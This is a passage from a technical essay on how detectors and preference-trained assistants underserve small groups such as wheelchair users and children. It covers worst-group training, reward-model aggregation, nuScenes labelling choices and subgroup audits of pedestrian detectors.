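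The theorem is weaker for cameras than it sounds. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a pixel can only be so bright, so confidence cannot grow without end. An image of a street with a reclining wheelchair user in it may also not be far from the training data, because it still shows a street. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a contrary pattern, in which predictions on increasingly unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant that is often close to the best guess the model could make without seeing the input.

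Neither pattern is reassuring in a pedestrian detector. Most candidate boxes contain only background, so the best blind guess is likely to be that nobody is there. A confident error might instead label the person as some other object. Hein and colleagues offer a training method that lowers confidence far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does so by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. These methods would help an identity check that passes doubtful cases to staff. But in a car that discards every low-scoring box, lower confidence could cause the software to miss an unusual pedestrian, unless it slows the car when confidence is low.

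### Users who leave

So far the groups' shares have been fixed. Hashimoto and colleagues considered systems that learn repeatedly from their own users, such as speech recognisers, and asked what happens when badly served users give up. In their model, the number of users $n_k$ in group $k$ changes from one round to the next as follows:

$$n_k(t+1) = n_k(t)\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of the group that stays, which falls as the group's error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The developer trains a new model on whoever is left.

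A system that starts out fair can come to neglect one group. In a simple example, one group of users wants the number −1, another wants +1, and the system must give everyone the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. While the groups are equal in size, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0, and both groups are equally dissatisfied. If chance leaves the first group slightly larger, that answer moves towards −1. More of the second group then leave, which moves it further. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the balance between the groups is unstable when the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training usually began to fail one of them badly after about 300 rounds.

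The loop requires that users respond strongly to errors and that helping one group harms the other. To measure the first condition, the researchers asked people to copy tweets using an autocomplete program and say whether they would keep using it. Some copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people across ten versions of the program, then simulated the rounds of leaving. They therefore recorded what people said after a short task, but did not observe anyone giving up a product they relied on.

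People do not always leave a service that treats them worse. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examined drivers on an online platform and found no evidence that minority newcomers left more often than other newcomers. Minority drivers in general were more likely to stay. Those drivers faced discrimination by other people, not errors by a model, but the finding is a reason to check the assumption that poorly served users leave. A disabled person who depends on a voice assistant may keep using it even if it works badly for them. The loop also does not describe pedestrians well, since a car's camera records them whether or not they like how it performs.

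*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to competing companies. It models users who sometimes pick the service that works best for them and sometimes stick with a favourite. A company learns only from the users who choose it. The researchers proved that when users follow their favourite at least half the time, in some markets a company's model becomes arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a good model for everyone exists. They call this the overspecialisation trap.

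One remedy is for a company to query its rivals' models and learn from the answers. This works if the market leader it queries has a good model, or if most of its rivals do. But the remedy does little for someone whose speech every company's system fails to recognise, because the borrowed answers would contain the same errors.

### Many small, unlike groups

None of these experiments involved disabled people, so applying their results to disability takes some inference. The most obvious plan, labelling disabled people as one group and giving that group more weight, can still neglect the group's less typical members. Suppose that 95 per cent of the mobility-aid users in a dataset are typical, and that the detector misses 5 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the others. The error for the whole group is 8.75 per cent, and worst-group training will try to lower that average, not the 80 per cent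 error among the atypical users.

Splitting the group further quickly produces too many groups to fill with examples. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) note in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values each attribute can take. Ten yes-or-no attributes, for things like equipment, posture and lighting, give 1,024 kinds of pedestrian. Most would have no pictures, so giving them more weight would not help.

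A very small group gains little from extra weight either. If a dataset has three pictures of people using a certain type of walker, multiplying their weight by 300 adds no new examples, and a large network can reduce the weighted error by memorising the three. Sagawa and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's error, where $n_k$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This made training put more weight on groups whose results were less likely to carry over to new members, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent. However, the main experiments had only four or six groups.

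Hashimoto and colleagues designed a method for cases where nobody knows the groups, as may happen with invisible or intermittent disabilities. It gives extra weight to examples that currently have high errors, on the reasoning that these will include any neglected group. The developer must choose the smallest group share to protect, $\alpha$. The method then guards against high error in every population within a statistical distance of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ from the real one. This distance is 16 for a group of 20 per cent and about 110,000 for one of 0.3 per cent.

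At such distances the guarantee becomes very loose, and the examples with high errors may be mostly bad labels or blurred pictures. The method can still do better than its guarantee. In one simulation it kept accuracy at 75 per cent for a group that made up 1 per cent of the data. But that group's points were clustered in one place, which makes it a poor model of disability.

Reweighting is more promising where small groups share features that a model can learn. Wheelchair users and people on mobility scooters both sit and travel on wheels, so pictures of one group may help a model recognize the other. Experiments are needed to find out how much such pictures help and how large the gaps are. Controlled tests of pedestrian detectors have begun to measure the gaps.

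### What a reward model does with a minority

Chat assistants learn from raters' choices between answers, and these choices produce an average of another kind. Suppose that 90 per cent of raters prefer answer A to a certain request and 10 per cent prefer answer B. The standard reward model, known as a Bradley-Terry model, matches this split by setting the gap between the two scores:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_B = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

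If 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, the reward model gives A a higher score, regardless of who is asking. An assistant that maximises this score gives A to everyone, including the people who prefer B.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can soften this. If that model gave A and B equally often, the trained one gives them in the ratio $9^{1/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$ the assistant gives B a tenth of the time, but it does so at random, so most of those answers go to people who prefer A. At $\beta = 0.2$ the ratio is 59,049 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the general effect, in which optimisation can amplify a bias that the reward model learned from its data.

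Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose 90% of people each gain 1 unit from A and nothing from B, while the other 10% each gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if everyone gets A and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 if everyone gets B. B does more good in total but loses, because a rater who cares ten times as much still has only one vote per comparison. A person who needs literal answers might be in this position if most raters only mildly prefer another kind.

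Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by how often it would win against each of the alternatives. In their example, the mostly well-off users of a college-admissions chatbot prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need it.

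The Borda count is not always harmful, since it ranks answers by average benefit when raters' differences amount to similar random noise around every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no fixed method can recover that ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons, because different populations can produce identical choices. They caution that following the strongest preferences can be dangerous too, since some people feel strongly about harmful things. The proof applies only to context that stays hidden from the reward model. A user who writes "please answer literally" has put the context into the request, and a reward model can learn to score answers accordingly.

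Real choices may carry some information about strength of preference, because people who hardly care choose less consistently. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, using the gains above. Majority members would then pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while minority members would almost always pick B. A's overall share would drop from 90 to 66 per cent, but A would still win.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can be for the average user. If each rater makes one comparison, any method has a worst case in which the best achievable average benefit is at least about β/2 times what the method delivers, where β is how steeply raters' choices follow their preferences. They proved that Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, matches this limit, and that standard preference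 training can do far worse. Nash learning would still pick A in the example, because A wins the only vote.

### Proposals for several kinds of user

One response is to show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score, with a wider range when people disagree about the answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. As intended, the scores became less certain when the two sets were mixed. Cautiously choosing answers by the low end of each range reduced how often the reward model favoured a harmful answer from 25 to 13 per cent. The method flags disagreement but does not identify who disagrees or what they need.

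In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply worst-group training to raters. Their method groups raters by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the assistant to raise the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. They also tested a single reward model trained on two groups together. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, the model's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70 to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy for the larger group rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

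In a small test, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary preference training produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. This test and the larger ones were much simpler than training on real users' preferences. A sentiment classifier and a length rule stood in for raters in the film test, and GPT-4 stood in for them in the larger tests. The simulated raters always fell into two clear-cut groups.

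The film test also had an answer that suited everybody. The earlier example has no such answer, so a max-min assistant would choose at random, giving A in 10 of every 11 conversations and B in the other. Each group would then gain about 0.91 units on average, whereas giving each person the answer they prefer would produce 1.9 units. Max-min training is therefore a way to choose a compromise and a poor substitute for finding out what the user wants.

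Other researchers propose fitting the reward to each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that errors accumulate for anyone in the minority on several matters at once, such as formality, detail and style. As with Daniels's airmen, the proportions multiply, so if 90 per cent of people share the majority's taste on each of five unrelated matters, only 59 per cent share it on all five.

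Few users supply enough data for a model of their own, so many methods for plural preferences describe each person as a mixture of common patterns. This may suit someone with an unusual combination of tastes better than someone whose needs match none of the patterns. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not yet applied methods for plural preferences to widely available models.

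### Scale and broad pretraining

An optimist might argue that larger models will solve this problem because they have the capacity to learn rare cases as well as common ones. Pretraining on a large, varied dataset may also teach a model what a wheelchair is before anyone trains it to detect pedestrians.

There is good evidence that larger models do better with rare material. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Quality rose with both model size and the number of papers on the topic. In three of four model families, a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while having ten times as many papers on a topic raised the score by only about 0.08. A larger model can apparently make up for much of a topic's rarity, at least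 when recalling references.

More data can also help, even when it adds no examples of the rare item. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when a word appeared equally often in both training sets.

The evidence from images is less encouraging. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available models that match images with text. Larger models tended to be better at ordinary object recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). But on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could both point to the wrong answer, the correlation between a model's size and its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst was only 0.05. The amount of training data still mattered, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did the way the data were selected.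 Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79 per cent accuracy on their worst group, against 54 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

Results from images of cars with misleading backgrounds may not apply to people with disabilities, and some of the difference between collections may come from the models that used them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy once researchers had balanced the classes in the final training data. Scale seems to help in some conditions but not others, and the conditions where it helps repeatedly involve attention to the data.

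Theory can settle part of the dispute by showing that scale alone does not solve the problem for preference training. A larger reward model with more comparisons from the same raters will only estimate the 90 per cent and ln 9 more precisely. The proof that comparisons cannot always reveal average benefit holds even with unlimited data. An assistant needs different information, such as who is asking or how much the answer matters to them.

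In theory, training a detector on an average will sacrifice a small group if the model cannot serve everyone, and Sagawa's experiments show that fitting everyone in training is not enough. The theory cannot establish whether a particular detector faces this conflict, or whether what it learned from other pictures carries over to a woman in a wheelchair. An overall score is also a poor guide. Two of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had almost the same accuracy in ordinary object recognition, 83.1 and 83.0 per cent, but on the worst group of cars one scored 86 per cent and the other 31.

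## How datasets define a person

Many label schemes for street scenes are public, so anyone can read how they define a person. One of the most influential belongs to nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The self-driving taxi company nuTonomy, later called Motional, released the full set in 2019. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), two of whom helped create nuScenes, describe it in *nuScenes Revisited* as the standard benchmark for many self-driving tasks.

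### From 23 classes to ten

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports that annotators sorted objects into 23 classes, seven of which describe people. The detection task, in which research teams compete to find objects in the scenes, has only ten classes, and "pedestrian" is the only human one. The researchers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, listing the removed classes as "void". The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card, a standard form for describing a dataset.

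| Annotated class | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | void |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | void |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | void |

The three void classes hold 1,970 boxes, or 0.9 per cent of the total in the table. Rarity alone does not explain their removal. Police officers, children and construction workers also have fewer than 10,000 boxes each, and police officers have fewer than strollers, but the researchers merged all three groups into the pedestrian class. They decided by similarity, treating a police officer as similar enough to other pedestrians to merge, but not a wheelchair user. They also removed a class of objects that people push or pull, although it has 24,605 boxes, so they did not follow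 the 10,000 rule strictly.

The annotators' list of labels was more inclusive than the detection task's. The full name of the wheelchair label is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", which classifies wheelchair users as a type of pedestrian. Annotators also counted seated people as pedestrians, marking 13,939 pedestrian boxes as "sitting or lying down". That is far more than all the wheelchair and stroller boxes combined, so most of these people must belong to classes that the detection task kept.

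The same person can also have many boxes. Annotators marked each scene twice a second, so someone in view for all 20 seconds has 40 boxes, and the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 people. The researchers chose the scenes by hand, partly to include rare classes such as ambulances and animals, so the scenes are not a random sample of city life.

Readers who rely on the data card could miss these labels. Its section on groups of people lists disabled adults with the note that wheelchair use is "not explicitly categorized", although the card also counts 503 wheelchair boxes.

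### What "void" does to scores and training

The task's basic measure of accuracy is the mean average precision, which averages AP over classes and distances:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

Here $C$ is the set of ten classes and $D$ is the set of distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detector's box is correct at distance $d$ if its centre is within $d$, measured along the ground, of the centre of a labelled object of the same class.

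The nuScenes average gives every class on its list the same weight, so motorcycles, with 12,617 boxes, affect the result as much as cars, with 493,322. This was partly a response to KITTI, an earlier driving dataset with a separate ranking for each class. Fong and colleagues report that most researchers who used KITTI compared their results only on cars. The nuScenes average makes the rarer classes on its list harder to ignore, but it leaves out any class that is not on the list.

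Removal can even lower a detector's score for correctly detecting the people removed. Suppose a test contains 991 labelled pedestrians and 9 people in the void classes, about the proportion in the table. One detector finds 950 of the pedestrians and also marks all 9 of the others as pedestrians. Those 9 boxes match no labelled pedestrian, so they count as false alarms, and the detector's precision is 950 out of 959, or 99.1 per cent. A second detector that finds the same 950 pedestrians but misses the other 9 people scores higher, with a precision of 100 per cent. The penalty is small, and it can disappear when somebody is pushing the wheelchair, because the extra box may match a companion whom the detector would otherwise have missed.

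Training can have a similar effect. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolkit for training detectors, uses the same ten classes for nuScenes. According to its guide, *NuScenes Dataset*, the software ignores a box labelled −1, meaning no class. If the program only drops the box, training treats the wheelchair user as background, like the unlabelled woman at the kerb. A program could avoid this by leaving that part of the scene out of the error calculation.

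Even where training treats these people as background, the direct effect is probably weak, because there are about 110 pedestrian boxes for each void box. A detector may still mark a wheelchair user as a pedestrian because of what it has learned from everyone else. The larger loss may be that it learns nothing useful from 503 examples of wheelchair users.

### A chair or a wheelchair

Other datasets define the category in words. *InfraParis* (Franchi, Hariat and colleagues, 2023) describes 7,301 annotated images from Paris and its surroundings. Its "person" class covers people who are walking, standing or sitting on surfaces such as the ground, benches or chairs, including toddlers and people pushing bicycles. A "rider" is "a human employing a device to traverse a distance", and the devices include bicycles, horses, rollerblades, wheelchairs and road-cleaning vehicles. Someone sitting in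 a wheelchair is therefore labelled a rider rather than a person.

This may do little harm when the task is to assign a class to every pixel, because "rider" is a class there too. But Franchi and colleagues annotated only "person" for the detection task, so a wheelchair user in these images has no bounding box, although nothing in the written definition suggests that she is less human than the person on the café chair. The researchers followed the class scheme of Cityscapes, an older collection of street scenes from 50 cities, to make it easier to adapt models from one dataset to the other.

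Separating riders from people on foot is useful because a self-driving car has to predict how each will move, and cyclists travel faster than walkers and turn differently. Wheelchair users fit this division badly, since they travel on wheels but often at walking pace, and they use pavements and crossings.

The same problem came up in OpenSCENARIO, a standard for describing simulated traffic. ASAM's *Categorization of wheelchairs* (2019) records a query asking why the standard classed wheelchairs as pedestrians rather than vehicles, and whether the choice depended on how they move or where they travel. The maintainers closed the query without making a change. Wheelchair users fall with pedestrians if people are grouped by where they travel, but with cyclists if they are grouped by whether they use wheels. A developer could also use "person" as the class and record "wheelchair" as an attribute.

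Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, written for a video dataset of human activities, defines a person as "An individual human being", with no mention of movement. This includes everybody, but annotators need further instructions before they can draw a box, such as whether to include a person's wheelchair. In one document, Scale AI, a data-labelling company, puts people in wheelchairs and people pushing strollers or bicycles in a class called "Pedestrian with Object", and instructs annotators to draw one box around both the person and the object.

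Some labels describe the body in more detail. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has published images in which annotators marked up to 14 points on a person, including shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles, and recorded whether each point was visible. This should help a model follow how pedestrians move, but the template assumes a body with two arms and two legs. If a scheme lets annotators mark a knee as hidden but not as absent, they have to record an amputee's missing leg as hidden or leave it out. Either way, the data does not distinguish the amputee's body from a typical one partly hidden behind a parked car.

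### How a class list spreads

Copying an existing list of classes lets researchers compare results and reuse software. Caesar and colleagues published the nuScenes classes and annotation instructions hoping that the industry would standardise on them, and the ride-hailing company Lyft soon released a driving dataset in the nuScenes format.

*DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset, recorded on an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night. Its annotators used 12 classes, including "OtherPedestrian" for pedestrians using devices such as wheelchairs or electric mobility aids. The researchers then converted the 12 classes to nuScenes classes to make the dataset compatible with established benchmarks.

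The nuScenes detection task treats wheelchair users as void, meaning that they are left out of scoring. Rößle and colleagues used the nuScenes format but merged wheelchair users with adult pedestrians, so a detector gets credit for finding them. Developers can therefore use another dataset's format without repeating all its exclusions.

The conversion merges "OtherPedestrian" with ordinary pedestrians, so detection of the smaller class can no longer be measured separately. DrivIng contains 758 tracks of ordinary pedestrians, where a track follows one person through the recording, and only 5 of "OtherPedestrian", none of them at night. A detector that missed all five would lose less than one percentage point of recall on the merged class, counting by track. The "OtherPedestrian" boxes are also shorter, averaging 1.16 metres high compared with 1.66 metres for other pedestrians. Checking whether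 this difference affects detection requires the original labels.

### Labelling 90,000 people again

Most driving datasets record too little about people to show who is in them. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, therefore added labels for more than 90,000 people in six datasets, including nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with more varied pictures. Five annotators recorded each person's age group, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and whether the person was in a group.

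The five annotators first labelled a set of images together in one room, compared their answers and agreed on guidelines. Each then labelled the same sample of several thousand people, so that the researchers could measure how often the annotators agreed. The annotators divided the remaining images between them. They could answer "unknown", and could report objects such as poles and trees that the original datasets had wrongly labelled as people. The figures below are percentages of the people they labelled.

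| Dataset | Children | Wheelchair users | Dark skin | Skin tone unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71 | 0 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32 | 0 | 0.7 | 48.1 |
| CityPersons | 2.34 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 33.0 |
| BDD100K | 0.94 | 0.08 | 11.8 | 28.8 |
| nuImages | 0.95 | 0.04 | 18.0 | 11.5 |

If the researchers met their target number of people for each dataset, the percentages amount to about 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people, about 38 of them in EuroCity Persons. Men outnumbered women in every dataset. The gap was widest in nuImages, where annotators labelled 63 per cent of people as male and 26 per cent as female.

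These percentages do not show whether the datasets contain fewer wheelchair users than the streets did, because nobody counted the people on the streets. Steps or broken pavements may also keep some wheelchair users at home, where a camera car cannot record them. Whatever the cause, the absolute number matters for training, and a model trained on KITTI's street images will have few examples of wheelchair users to learn from, if any.

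The study may undercount some groups. The annotators labelled only people who appeared large enough in the image to judge. A child or a seated person takes up less of the image than a standing adult at the same distance, so the size limit probably excluded them more often. The labels for transport were pedestrian, wheelchair, bicycle and personal mobility device, such as an electric scooter. People who walk with canes, crutches or walkers had no separate label, so the study has no count of them.

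The new labels involve judgements too. All five annotators agreed on means of transport for 91 per cent of the shared sample, but on sex for only 60 per cent and on skin tone for 53 per cent. Fernández Llorca and colleagues asked them to record sex as male or female according to "traditional" appearance, while acknowledging that gender is not binary and that appearance may not match a person's identity. One image showed somebody with a masculine build carrying a bag and looking into a shop window, with face and hair out of view. Three annotators chose a sex and two marked it unclear. The label records how a person looked to a stranger, which may be enough to study how a detector responds to appearance, but it does not establish anyone's gender.

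Raw agreement can also be misleading when almost everyone belongs to one group. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For age, kappa was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, even though $P$ was 94.7 per cent. Most of the people were adults, so annotators who answered at random in the same proportions would have agreed 90.9 per cent of the time. For means of transport, kappa was 0.84, which mostly reflects how well annotators distinguished pedestrians from cyclists, because there were too few wheelchair users to affect it much.

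### Whether rare people can have a score

The organisers of a benchmark can reasonably object that a tiny class produces a meaningless score. If nuScenes had an eleventh class for wheelchairs, that class would determine one eleventh of the mean average precision. About 18 per cent of the scenes with public labels are set aside for validation, which developers use to test a model while they build it. If the wheelchair boxes were spread evenly, the validation set would contain about 89 of them, possibly from only three people, and a detector's rank could change because of how it handled those three.

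This is a good reason not to rank detectors separately on wheelchair users, but it does not justify removing those users. Merging the 503 boxes with the pedestrian class would have enlarged that class by 0.2 per cent without adding an unstable score. Wheelchair users' different shape would not have prevented matches, because the benchmark compares the centres of boxes, not their overlap. A separate measure of box-size error might have become slightly worse.

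Merging hides failures, as in DrivIng, so the original labels still matter. An organiser could count wheelchair users as pedestrians in the main ranking and publish a subgroup audit alongside it, using labels that have been public since 2019. If the nuScenes boxes come from 13 people and a detector finds 8 of them, its true recall for wheelchair users could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 86 per cent. A sample this small is too imprecise to rank two good detectors, but it could reveal one that misses nearly everyone in a wheelchair.

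A more lasting solution is to collect more examples. The nuImages team chose about three-quarters of its pictures because they were difficult for a detector, with a particular focus on rare classes such as bicycles. Yet only 0.04 per cent of the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in nuImages used wheelchairs, so a general search for difficult pictures may not find many wheelchair users. Fong and colleagues conclude that future datasets should focus even more on rare situations, which they say cause most accidents involving self-driving cars.

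### Public lists and private ones

Car companies can train their detectors on classes other than those in public benchmarks. Scale AI, whose annotators labelled nuScenes, has its own "Pedestrian with Object" class, which shows that a commercial labelling scheme can include wheelchair users. A car company's private data might contain thousands of examples of wheelchair users, or fewer than nuScenes does, and outsiders cannot easily check.

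Written rules also don't fully describe what annotators did. Fong and colleagues report that Scale AI checked the nuScenes labels in several rounds without documenting the procedure, although the dataset's creators then ran their own checks. An annotator in a hurry may mislabel a wheelchair user as an adult, which would put that person back in the pedestrian class.

A car's behaviour depends on more than its list of classes. Its laser sensor may register something solid at the kerb even if the detector has no name for it, and the braking software may respond to any obstacle in the car's path. A company could also label every wheelchair user correctly and still set a threshold that discards most of the detector's boxes around them. The class list of nuScenes, a widely used benchmark, shows that detectors get no credit for finding people in wheelchairs. To measure how often a detector misses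 them, researchers have to run it on images in which those people are labelled with boxes.

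## Controlled tests of pedestrian detectors

Early subgroup audits of pedestrian detectors covered age and sex, because annotators can guess both from an ordinary street photograph. They compared groups by miss rate, the percentage of labelled people that a detector fails to find. Tests involving people with mobility aids came later, and most measured whether a detector could identify the aid.

### An audit with about 41 children

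Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled people by age and sex in test images from the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Brandão did the labelling alone and counted anyone before puberty as a child. The audit covered 589 people, about 41 of them children, who were near the camera and at most partly hidden. A public benchmark already had results for 33 detection methods on these images, so Brandão did not need to run the detectors again.

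Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. The gap averaged 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 across the best 24. (The paper prints these gaps as 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points, but its ratios make sense only if the numbers are fractions.) Miss rates averaged about 1 point higher for women than for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

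With 41 children, a 4-point gap is fewer than two children. The paper's statistical test does not resolve this problem, because it compares methods that were all tested on the same 41 children. A few children who were hard to detect could have raised the miss rate for all 33 methods. Only two of the methods used deep networks, the many-layered networks that modern detectors use, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

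### Eight detectors and 591 children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two annotators independently labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, and a third person settled disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. One of the four sets already had skin-tone labels for 2,724 people with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin.

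All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The figures below come from a later version of the study and cover all the children and a random 80 per cent of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed (%) | Children missed (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7 | 42.5 | 29.8 | 3.3 |
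| RetinaNet | 14.3 | 44.3 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2 | 46.5 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4 | 53.5 | 17.1 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5 | 50.4 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 1.4 |

A fairness score is hard to interpret without the underlying miss rates. By the ratio of child to adult miss rates, the two R-CNN detectors are the least fair, at about five to one, but they also missed the fewest children. PRNet has a low ratio because it missed so many adults. Brandão noticed the same problem in 2019, when the most accurate method missed children at nearly twice the adult rate but still detected more of them than the next-best method did.

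The sample is large enough to support a gap of this size. With 591 children, a miss rate of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points. Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with fewer and fewer adults to check whether the imbalance between the groups had produced the result. This check adds little, because dropping adults at random should leave the percentage missed about the same, as it did.

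Size may explain much of the gap. Children have smaller boxes than adults, and the people all the detectors missed had smaller boxes than the people they found. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults who appeared equally tall in the image, so they could not separate size from other differences, such as a child's proportions or way of moving. If height in the image is the main cause, wheelchair users should have some of the same disadvantage, because they are seated.

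### What changed between versions

Li and colleagues revised their results substantially, so people who quote the study may be using figures it no longer contains. The table gives each gap in miss rates in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Children and adults, by day | 22.05 | 22.45 |
| Children and adults, at night | 26.63 | 25.48 |
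| Women and men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.52 | 0.44 |

The findings about children and about women at night both held. The overall gap between children and adults is smaller than both the day and the night gaps because a larger share of the adults than of the children appeared in night-time images, where detectors miss everyone more often. In the early version, the detectors missed 40.1 per cent of women and 36.6 per cent of men at night, but about 20 per cent of each by day. The abstract of the published article, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), still reports significant gender bias at night, repeats the figure of 20.14 for children and mentions no gap for skin tone.

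The gap of 7.52 points for skin tone came almost entirely from two detectors. In the early version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.78 per cent of people with darker skin, against 8 and 11 per cent of people with lighter skin. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the later version's breakdown by image contrast, YOLOX and RetinaNet missed only 2 to 5 per cent of people with darker skin. The two detectors are built differently, so their identical early miss rates for darker skin suggest an error in the data or code. Whether or not there was one, the study no longer supports the claim that these detectors generally miss people with darker skin more often. Such a gap could still exist in other detectors or in worse light.

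### Hidden legs and side views

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also compared how often detectors missed pedestrians depending on which body parts were hidden. At a threshold of 0.50, ALFNet missed people with a hidden left ankle about 32 percentage points more often than people whose left ankle was visible. The difference for a hidden left eye was about 4 points. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors they tested, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a difference of about 9 points for the ankle.

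These detectors seem to depend heavily on legs. The evidence is not conclusive, because an object that hides an ankle, such as a parked car, often hides the knee and hip as well. A wheelchair's frame or a blanket can also cover the lower legs, so the result is a reason to expect trouble detecting wheelchair users. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not label mobility aids, and a detector might learn to recognise the chair instead of the legs.

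The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road in front of a car usually appears to its camera.

### Detectors trained on mobility aids

Four projects have collected images of people with mobility aids and trained detectors on them, or built simulated scenes for that purpose. Their results look surprisingly good for wheelchair users, but the projects tested something different from the age audits, which looked for people that finished detectors missed. In most of the work on mobility aids, researchers first trained the detector on the new classes and then scored how well it distinguished them.

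Sharma, Hade and Tian gathered 2,000 pictures, mainly from the internet, for *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*. They sorted the people into four classes: children, elderly people, people with a visible physical disability, and everybody else ("non-vulnerable"). The disability class included users of wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. After training, all five detectors scored best on this class, with an average precision of 61 to 68, compared with 37 to 48 on the non-vulnerable class and 29 to 52 on elderly people.

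The detectors may have scored low on elderly people because they misclassified them rather than missed them. Two of the detectors often labelled elderly people as non-vulnerable. Age is harder to recognise than a wheelchair, and the first author decided who looked 50 or older. The collection also left out people too small to identify in the background, and a published photograph of a wheelchair user probably shows the person more clearly than a car's camera would. Sharma and colleagues did find that all the detectors often failed to detect pedestrians of any class in pictures with dark backgrounds.

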